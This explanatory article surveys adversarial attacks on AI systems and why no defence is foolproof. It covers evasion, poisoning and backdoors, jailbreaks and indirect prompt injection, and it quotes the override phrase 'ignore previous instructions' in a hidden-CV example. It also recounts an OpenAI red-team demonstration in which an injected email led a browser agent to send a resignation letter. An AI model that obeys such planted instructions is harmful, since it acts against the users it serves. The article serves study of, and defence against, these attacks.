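# Why AI systems have no foolproof defence against adversarial attacks, and what layered protection achieves

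## What is an adversarial attack on an AI system, and what would a foolproof defence be?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave by manipulating its inputs, its training data or its surroundings. For example, an attacker might put stickers on a road sign so that a car's vision software mistakes it for a different sign, or hide a sentence in a web page so that a chatbot summarising the page does something its user never asked for. The system's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in data, and the attacker finds an input, or a way to tamper with the data, that makes those patterns give the wrong result, even though the software has no bug in the usual sense. The term as used here excludes ordinary cyberattacks, such as stealing an administrator's password, and errors that occur when nobody is trying to trick the system.

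Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks, is older than chatbots. Researchers showed in 2004 that simple spam filters were vulnerable to them, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them against neural networks. The field's usual classification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) sorts known attacks by type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

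### The main kinds of attack

The taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive AI takes an input and returns a label or a number, such as "spam" or a forecast of next month's sales. Generative AI produces new content such as text or images, and its best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Most industrial applications were still predictive when the taxonomy came out in March 2025. The distinction matters for security because a classifier can only pick a wrong answer from a fixed list, whereas a language model can output anything people can write, including commands for other software to run.

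In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without changing the model. One research team put black and white stickers on road signs and caused a classifier to misread them. Another printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or be identified as someone else. Criminals tend to use simpler methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

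Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from the mail it received, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt it so that later malicious messages would get through. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that is harder to detect. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns to connect the patch with the label, so it misclassifies any image with the patch but works normally on everything else.

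A privacy attack seeks information that a model reveals. An attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data by querying the model and studying its answers. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, the presence of someone's record alone reveals their diagnosis.

The remaining two classes apply to generative AI. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. The typical case is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For instance, researchers found that a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word would comply when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. Vassilev and colleagues describe many jailbreaks as requests that fall outside the examples covered by safety training but that the model is still capable enough to understand.

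In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the system will process later, and the victim is often the user. A malicious email could instruct an email assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which would make the prompt a kind of worm. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still puts prompt injection at the top of its list for applications built on language models, although the number of actual incidents has been limited.

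### Why small changes can fool a model

In an evasion attack, a model can confidently put two images in different classes even though a person can hardly tell them apart. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes a reason that can be understood with little more than multiplication and addition.

Take a model with a linear score, whose job is to tell handwritten 7s from 3s. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, $x_i$, by a fixed weight, $w_i$, and adds up the results together with a constant $b$:

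$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The answer is "7" if the score is positive and "3" if it is negative. An attacker who wants a higher score brightens each pixel with a positive weight and darkens each pixel with a negative one, all by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, so every change raises the score.

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to see. A single pixel shifts the score by a trivial 0.0002 on average. All of them together shift it by

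$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.$$

Whether a shift of 2 is large depends on the scores. With the standard (logistic) conversion from scores to probabilities, a score of −1 means a 27% chance that the digit is a 7, and a score of +1 means a 73% chance. So a shift of 2 can turn a fairly confident answer into an equally confident opposite one.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. Its average effect is zero, and if every weight is 0.01 in size, its typical effect (the standard deviation) is 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore cope very well with grainy pictures and still be highly vulnerable to attack. The attacker's shift also grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the shift would be only 0.02.

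Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their linear classifier got 1.6% of ordinary 3s and 7s wrong, and 99% wrong after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25. People can see a change that large, but they can still read the digits easily. With photographs, the changes can be far smaller. In one demonstration, changing each pixel by about one brightness step altered the answer given by GoogLeNet, a deep neural network for recognising images.

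Deep networks are not linear, though, so this explanation is less certain for them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly around any given image, so the same arithmetic applies. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct test that contradicted this assumption. The networks' response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum above is exact for linear models and proves that many tiny changes can be enough, but not that this is the whole reason deep networks fail. Vassilev and colleagues mention that models may also fail because they rely on image features that do not match human perception.

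### Hidden instructions, and what agents add

Language models work on text, and an attacker often does not need to keep changes to that text small. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's tool sends a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives both instructions in a single run of text and may follow the candidate's.

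Marking the CV as data doesn't fully protect a language model, although the same approach works in older software. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a form field and the database ran it. The cure is to pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and the recruiter's sentence and the candidate's sentence are both tokens. Developers can put labels around the CV and train the model to give priority to text outside them. Both measures make injection harder, but the labels are tokens too, and training gives the model only a tendency to follow them.

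So far the worst outcome is that a weak candidate gets an interview. An attack can do more harm when the model is part of an agent, which is software that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools. The software sends the model a prompt, turns the output into an action such as opening a web page, running code or sending an email, then adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process. Each web page or file it retrieves may contain an outsider's instructions, and the model's outputs now have consequences outside the conversation.

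If the recruitment tool had access to the applicant database and an email account, an attacker could use the hidden text in the CV to request other candidates' personal details instead of an interview. David C advises designers to assume that the damage could be as bad as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. The list of tools is therefore as important as the model. NIST has also shifted its attention towards agents. On 9 November it published a draft of the taxonomy's next edition that focuses on them, and it is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

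### Threat models and adaptive attackers

Judging a defence requires some idea of who is attacking. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the CV tool, it might be that the attacker wants an interview, can write anything in one CV, cannot change the tool's code, and has never seen the model's internals. Changing any of these assumptions changes the problem. A candidate who can apply fifty times under different names is harder to defend against, and so is one who works for the company that supplies the model.

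Attackers differ most in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the model's structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Researchers study white-box attacks, even though they may seem unrealistic, because they show the worst an attacker could do.

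Keeping a model's internals secret also gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build the attack against it, and then use that attack on the real target. This often works because different models tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

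An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to beat it. Suppose the recruiter installs a filter that blocks any CV containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". If the filter is tested on old attacks that all use this phrase, it blocks every one, but the test doesn't include attackers who know about the filter. An adaptive candidate gets past it by wording the request differently. As David C points out, there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

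### Average-case accuracy and worst-case robustness

Developers normally measure a model's accuracy, or average-case performance, by testing it on examples that resemble the inputs it will receive in use and counting how often it is right. Robustness is a measure of worst-case performance, and a model can score very high on accuracy and close to zero on robustness. With the same weights, the classifier of 3s and 7s was right 98.4% of the time on ordinary images and 1% of the time under attack.

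The difference is easy to write down. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer, and $L$ the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's answer is. Ordinary testing looks at $L(f(x), y)$, averaged over many inputs. Now let $S$ be the set of changes that the threat model permits. The worst-case loss on an input is

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(f(x + \delta),\, y).$$

The formula gives the model's loss under the most damaging permitted change $\delta$. For text, $x + \delta$ means the document after the attacker has edited it. The score for the whole model is the average of this worst-case loss over many inputs.

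For a linear score, the maximum is easy to find. If $S$ allows each pixel to move by up to $\varepsilon$, the most harmful change lowers the right answer's score by $\varepsilon \times (|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|)$, which in the earlier example is $0.02 \times 100 = 2$. For an image of a 7 with score $s$, the usual loss, called the logistic loss, is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and the worst-case loss is $\log(1 + e^{2-s})$. If the score is 1, the attack lowers it to −1, which flips the answer and raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

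Large neural networks offer no such shortcut. Mathematical verification can determine the worst case for some networks, but Vassilev and colleagues describe it as computationally expensive and hard to scale up. Testing every possibility is infeasible, because twenty words of hidden text drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow $10^{80}$ combinations, and a CV has room for far more. In practice, testers search for harmful changes as cleverly as they can. Finding one refutes a claim of complete protection, but finding none does not prove the claim, because the true maximum may still be higher than anything they came across, and a better search next year may reach it.

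### What "foolproof" would require

When NIST announced an earlier edition of the taxonomy in January 2024, it warned developers that no foolproof defence existed, but it did not define "foolproof". A reasonable definition is that the defence stops every attack within the stated threat model, does not raise too many false alarms by treating harmless inputs as attacks, and leaves the system useful for the job its owner wants done.

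A foolproof defence has to stop every attempt, because even a small failure rate can give a persistent attacker a good chance of success. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An adaptive attacker should do better, since they can learn from each failure and may well be able to reuse an input that works. How much this matters depends on the threat model. A job candidate who can submit only one CV is much less likely to get through than a program that can try all night.

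How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged items. Suppose 10,000 CVs come in and ten of them contain hidden instructions. A detector catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 CVs, so roughly ten out of every eleven flagged CVs are harmless. A recruiter could check all the flagged CVs in an afternoon, but if the tool rejects them automatically, about 100 people wrongly lose their chance of a job.

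The last two conditions are necessary because a system could otherwise stop every attack by refusing every input. A recruitment tool that rejects all CVs unread will never follow a hidden instruction, so no candidate can trick it into granting an interview. But its false positive rate is also 100%, which makes it useless to the recruiter. Similarly, an image classifier that answers "7" to every input is perfectly robust, because no change to any pixel can alter its answer, but it gets every other digit wrong.

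Milder versions of this trade-off are common, and some are sensible. For example, the recruiter could replace CVs with a form made up only of tick boxes. Candidates would have nowhere to write hidden instructions, but the recruiter would lose most of the information an employer gets from a CV. The recruiter would have to judge whether the form was still useful.

A defence can also meet all three conditions on paper if its threat model is too narrow. For example, it might provably withstand any change of up to 0.02 per pixel, with few false alarms and good accuracy. It would be foolproof under that threat model, but it would offer no assurance against a sticker on a road sign, which changes a small part of the image by much more than that.

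## Why do official bodies say there is no complete defence?

Government agencies and AI companies agree that nobody has a complete defence today, but they differ on whether that will change. Some say that nobody has found one yet, others that nobody may ever find one, and the US standards institute now says that one is mathematically impossible for a large class of systems. This matters because a company that expects a fix next year can hold back a risky product until then, while one that expects no fix has to design the product so that a successful attack does little damage.

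### NIST's position in 2024 and 2025

The phrase "no foolproof defense" comes from NIST's January 2024 news release announcing its taxonomy. NIST twice added "as yet", so the wording is less final than it sounds. Apostol Vassilev, one of the taxonomy's authors, said the available defences lacked robust assurances and encouraged other researchers to develop better ones. He also said that some theoretical problems remained unsolved and that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling snake oil.

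The main reason NIST gave was that training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter. Vassilev's co-author Alina Oprea added that an attacker could poison a model by controlling a few dozen training samples, a tiny share of the total. This is a good reason to doubt that a developer can rule out poisoning, but it doesn't explain the other attacks. The classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s failed under attack even though nobody had tampered with its training data, and a clean dataset would not stop a job candidate from hiding text in a CV.

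Vassilev and colleagues explain this more fully in the 2025 edition by comparing machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. The taxonomy says designers may want to assume that indirect prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material, because current protections are incomplete. It lists three obstacles to better protection.

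One obstacle is that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose one image classifier gets 96% of ordinary images and 30% of attacked images right, while another gets 88% and 60%. Neither is better on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting defences by accuracy and robustness, then discarding any that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining defences are all compromises, and in most cases there is no mathematical way to choose the best. Training for robustness may also make a model's results less fair. An owner might accept these losses in return for strong protection, so the trade-off doesn't show that complete protection is impossible.

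Mathematical results also imply that fully robust systems may be impossible without additional assumptions. Some of the results the taxonomy cites are more definite than this. One is that model-based detection can't prevent all impermissible outputs. Another is that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer leaves the model open to attack.

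The last reason is that researchers struggle to measure progress. Teams test their defences under different assumptions, so their results are rarely comparable. The inventors of a defence ought to try hard to break it themselves, but this is slow and difficult. New defences therefore often look very powerful until somebody attacks them in a way their inventors had not foreseen. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 publications on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, so the problem isn't a lack of effort. But if one of those papers did contain a complete defence, today's tests could not distinguish it from one that nobody had broken yet.

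### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a narrower argument, about prompt injection in one kind of model, and gives a more definite reason. David C made the argument in a signed blog post on 8 December 2025, so it has less formal standing than the centre's guidance. He says that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect the same fix to work against prompt injection.

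SQL injection works when a programmer joins a fixed command, such as "find the customer called", to whatever a website visitor typed, so that the database can't distinguish the programmer's text from the visitor's. Attackers have exploited this weakness for nearly 30 years, sometimes to copy or alter an entire database.

With a parameterised query, the website first sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database works out what the command means. The name then goes into the blank separately, and the database treats it only as text to compare with other text. The structure of the command is already settled, so nothing the visitor types can change it. Clever wording doesn't help the attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Where programmers use parameterised queries properly, they are close to a foolproof defence against this one attack,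 because they stop every attempt, raise no false alarms and leave the database as useful as before.

A SQL query with a blank for user input fixes its instructions before the input is added, so the input cannot change them. A language model has no such separation, because every token it produces can depend on everything in the prompt, including the last line of a stranger's CV. Labels, training and filters only make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

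The argument is strong for today's models but weaker as a prediction, because somebody might build a model that does enforce a boundary. David C mostly writes "may never", but at one point he argues that the risk can't be mitigated. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP's work, identifies the same cause but is more open to the possibility of a solution. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Fogel wants defenders to rely on fast detection and containment until models and the software that runs them can enforce a firm separation of privileges.

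Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data might not be enough. A database can look up a customer's name without the name changing the query, but a recruiter wants the CV to influence the model's score. A user may also ask an assistant to follow the directions in a colleague's email, so the data contains instructions that the assistant should follow. The model would still have to distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, and it could get this wrong.

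David C concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should reconsider using a language model at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults, and companies are now building language models into most of their applications.

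### OpenAI's comparison with scams

Two weeks later, the AI developer OpenAI said much the same about its own web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which has an agent that can click, type and open pages on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams and social engineering, which trick people rather than machines. Attackers adapt, and a browser agent reads text written by strangers almost everywhere, from calendar invitations to shared documents. The company also described deterministic guarantees, which promise that an attack cannot work rather than show that it rarely does, as challenging.

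OpenAI had been attacking its own agent. It trained a language model to write prompt injections and gave it a simulator that showed how the agent would react to each draft, including the agent's private reasoning, so the attacking model could revise the draft and try again. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the task and sent the resignation letter instead.

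The company then trained the agent against the new attacks and released an improved version. It gave no success rates from before or after, so the demonstration shows that such attacks were possible, but not how often they worked or how much the update helped. The admission is somewhat credible because a company selling an agent has an obvious interest in calling it safe, though it also has an interest in keeping expectations low. The comparison with scams is an analogy and proves nothing about the future, but it does suggest a sensible standard. OpenAI hopes that people will one day trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Such colleagues still sometimes fall for scams, which is why employers limit how much money any one of them can send.

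### Joint advice from six agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five co-authoring agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The co-authors include the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and they do not predict whether anyone will solve it. For instance, a phishing email could contain a prompt that causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. The agencies recommend filters and checks on everything an agent reads, but say that strong controls of this kind only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

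Their main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since it may be safer to simplify a tedious process or drop it. Current practice is quite different. The agencies note in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

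The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A resilient agent stops and asks a person when it is uncertain, and keeps some of its functions when a part fails. Reversibility means the operator can undo what the agent did, or go back to an earlier version of the agent that behaved well. If an attacker tricks an agent into archiving the wrong files, someone can move them back, but nobody can undo a permanent deletion, so the agencies want a person to approve actions of that kind first. Containment limits how far the damage spreads. For example, operators can deny agents write access to the logs, so that an attacker who controls an agent can't use it to erase the evidence.

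The agencies say all this applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They don't specify how to judge when that has happened, but their view of evaluation suggests it's a long way off. Tests of agents can give different results after a minor change of wording, and they cover only some of the conditions in which an agent will work. The agencies believe such gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

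### From "not yet" to "never"

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced that Vassilev had published a proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of what a finite set of rules can prove. Vassilev claims that some prompt will always get round the rules, and that adding a rule to block it will still leave another prompt that works.

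"Not yet", "may never" and "cannot" need different kinds of support. A long record of broken defences justifies "not yet" and gives good reason to distrust the next product, but it can't show that every future one will fail. Language models as developers build them today have no boundary between instructions and data, which justifies something close to "cannot" for them and "may never" for their successors. Only a proof can justify an unqualified "cannot", and then only for systems and attacks that fit its assumptions. Vassilev's result is about guardrails and prompts, so it doesn't settle whether an image classifier can withstand changes of 0.02 per pixel.

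The official statements are also less independent than the number of agencies suggests. Vassilev spoke for the 2024 edition, was first author of the 2025 edition and wrote the 2026 proof, so the move from "not yet" to "never" largely reflects how one scientist's view developed. David C works for the UK centre, which is one of the six agencies that wrote the Five Eyes statement.

A proof that a harmful prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is to find, so defenders can still try to make the search harder. Vassilev advises red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to keep updating the guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

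Some invented numbers show how this could work. If each attempt costs an attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average and costs

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs 10 cents and a defence stops 99% of them, a successful attack costs 10 dollars on average. An attacker who gains 50 dollars from each success makes a profit. If red teaming and updates raise the share of blocked attempts to 99.9%, each success costs 100 dollars on average and the attacker loses money.

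But an attacker who finds a working prompt can often use it again. If it works on 20 victims before the developer blocks it, the cost per victim falls from 100 dollars to 5, and the attack becomes profitable again. So the speed of updates matters as well as the strength of the guardrails. Similarly, Vassilev says that in ordinary software, a flaw that attackers discover at one company soon turns up in attacks on others. Good recovery plans reduce the victim's losses from each successful attack and sometimes the attacker's gains. None of this deters an attacker who doesn't care about profit, such as a hostile state with a large budget.

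OpenAI's automated attacker shows that a developer can automate this kind of search. The company expects to stay ahead because it has a lot of computing power and can see its agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. Outsiders can also automate their searches, so the balance of effort between attackers and defenders may shift in either direction.

### The case that guarantees are attainable

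Researchers are also looking for provable defences. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a specification for every permitted input. The method has long been used in avionics and cryptography, but it is so expensive that it is mostly limited to cases where regulators require it. Vassilev and colleagues think it could supply "much-needed security guarantees" for neural networks, especially in high-risk uses. Researchers would first have to extend it to the mathematical operations used in machine learning, scale it to today's large models, and keep up with rapid changes in the code, all at a price companies would pay.

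Certified defences are another way to counter poisoning. They use training methods that come with a proof that tampering within a stated limit won't change the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues call the results encouraging, but say the methods still need to work with more complex models and more general kinds of data, and that applying them to large language models is a separate challenge.

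This work doesn't contradict the official warnings, because the guarantees hold only within stated limits. It helps most where somebody can specify exactly what the system must do. A mathematician can work with "The answer must stay the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.02", but not with "Score this CV fairly and don't let the candidate manipulate you", which is the kind of task people routinely give language models. SQL injection still offers grounds for some optimism, because it was once very common and a change in how software passes text to a database made it rare.

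### How standards and law put it

Standards bodies and legislators have to turn "no complete defence" into duties that a company can meet. ETSI, a European standards organisation, did so in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the current version as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, replacing a technical specification from April of that year. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

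The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but ETSI doesn't expect these systems to withstand every attack. Under the standard's next principle, developers who identify a threat they can't resolve must tell the operators, who must tell the users. The standard also asks developers and operators to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain" after they have applied their controls.

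Many of the other requirements are preparations for a successful attack. Operators must keep logs and adapt their disaster recovery plans to cover attacks on AI. Developers and operators must write, test and maintain plans for incident handling and recovery. In the recruitment example, the supplier would have to warn the recruiter that hidden text can sway a score, and the recruiter would need a plan for re-scoring the CVs after an attack. A company could do all of this and still suffer a successful attack. ETSI also recommends some useful measures without requiring them, such as that operators make sure they can restore the system to a known good state.

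The EU's AI Act turns a similar idea into binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and that researchers study robustness to both. The Act deals with them separately. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults, and calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible". Its paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

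For these attacks, providers must choose technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, the solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples. The inclusion of measures beyond prevention suggests that legislators didn't expect prevention to work every time. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording seems broad enough to include it. The meaning of "appropriate" is less clear, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal paper, proposes tests for it.

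No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include software for screening job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A CV-scoring tool that a private employer bought this year could therefore stay in use without ever having to meet the requirement.

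## Has complete defence been proved impossible?

Nobody has proved that complete defence is impossible for every AI system. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of defence must fail under certain assumptions, and how much each theorem matters in practice depends on how well its assumptions fit real systems. For example, a theorem may show only that some language model nobody would build can defeat every filter, or "every filter" may mean only filters that run much faster than the model they protect.

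### Detecting altered images

A classifier could defend against altered images either by labelling them correctly or by detecting them and declining to answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two tasks are equivalent, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the attacker's changes. Many researchers had assumed that detection was much easier.

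In this theorem, a detector is a classifier with an extra answer, "reject". It succeeds on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within $\varepsilon$. A detector that rejects everything fails, because it rejects the originals too. The theorem shows how to turn a detector that succeeds at distance $\varepsilon$ on a given share of images into a classifier that never rejects and withstands any attack up to $\varepsilon/2$ on at least that share.

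Suppose the detector may reject an image changed by up to 0.02 per pixel but never gives it a wrong label, and an attacker changes an image of a 7 by up to 0.01 per pixel. The new classifier first shows the altered image to the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all the images within 0.01 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the original 7 is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 from the original, so the detector must have labelled it a 7. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

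The new classifier may be far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to search all the images near a given one when the detector is a deep network. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative. Nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more time to answer, and the shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than computing time does. Turning a detector into a classifier needs no extra data, so a claim to have a very good detector should be about as surprising as a claim to have a very good classifier.

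On this basis, 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined looked too good to be true. One was claimed to handle 75% of a standard set of small photographs, which implied that a classifier could be right on 75% of them under attacks half as large. The best existing classifier was right on only 30%. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Defences with mathematical guarantees, whose figures can't be inflated in this way, fitted the theorem closely. One classifier had a guarantee for 39% of the photographs against changes of up to four brightness steps per pixel, and one detector had a guarantee for 37% against changes of up to eight.

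This shows that good detectors will probably arrive together with good classifiers, not that good detectors are impossible. Human eyesight is a reason to think that good classifiers can exist. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Sticker attacks are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels the sticker covers. That measure doesn't have this property, so the theorem doesn't cover those attacks.

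### Making rare behaviour common

Safety training usually makes a language model's bad behaviour rare without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can make the rare behaviour dominant again.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of text from two sources, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

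$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. The model has no such parts inside it that an engineer could point to, and the formula only describes the probabilities of the text it produces. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
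- The bad source's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text came before.
- The sources stay distinguishable. For sentences drawn from the bad source, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities under the two sources averages more than some positive number $\beta$, however long the text gets.

The proof works like a detective updating the odds on a suspect. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is continuing in the manner of the bad source are

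$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies these odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so even very long odds soon shorten. Wolf and colleagues show that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as the attacker likes.

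For example, if the bad source has a weight of one in a million, $\beta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives $(13.8 + 4.6 + 1.4)/2 = 9.9$, so the attacker needs about ten sentences. If further training makes the bad source another million times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds two or three sentences. A fixed opening instruction from the developer also helps, but under some further assumptions the attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the instruction's.

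Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. They trained a copy to behave badly and fed sentences it generated to the original. The original began to behave badly after a few sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. They used the copy as a stand-in because nobody knows how to extract the bad source from a real model.

Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that has a non-zero chance of appearing, but it makes a stronger assumption, that the model contains a source that persistently produces the behaviour. A model that writes one rude sentence in a million at random and then carries on politely has a non-zero chance of being rude but no persistently rude source, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a prompt can make it reliably rude. Real chatbots do sometimes adopt a persona and keep it up, so the assumption is reasonable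 for some behaviours, but someone would have to check it for each model and behaviour.

The theorem also covers only the model, not any separate filter. The proof uses prompts made up of sentences typical of the bad source, such as a run of racist remarks, and a filter might detect these easily. The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer manages to remove the bad source completely.

### Forbidden answers in code

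Another option is to check the model's answer before the user sees it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two theoretical arguments that such checks can't be complete.

One argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It implies that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore can't decide, for every program a language model might write, whether it is malware. This holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard on real computers too.

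The other argument covers answers of limited length. Its first premise is that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for. Its second is a rule that if a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the recipient can decode. The conclusion is that a filter that has no information about which codes the user knows must either allow every output or forbid every output.

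To prove this, suppose the filter allows the sentence "The weather is fine" and forbids some text $F$. Some code turns $F$ into "The weather is fine". The user may know this code and may have asked the model to use it, so under the rule the filter must also forbid "The weather is fine". The same argument applies to every other sentence the filter allows.

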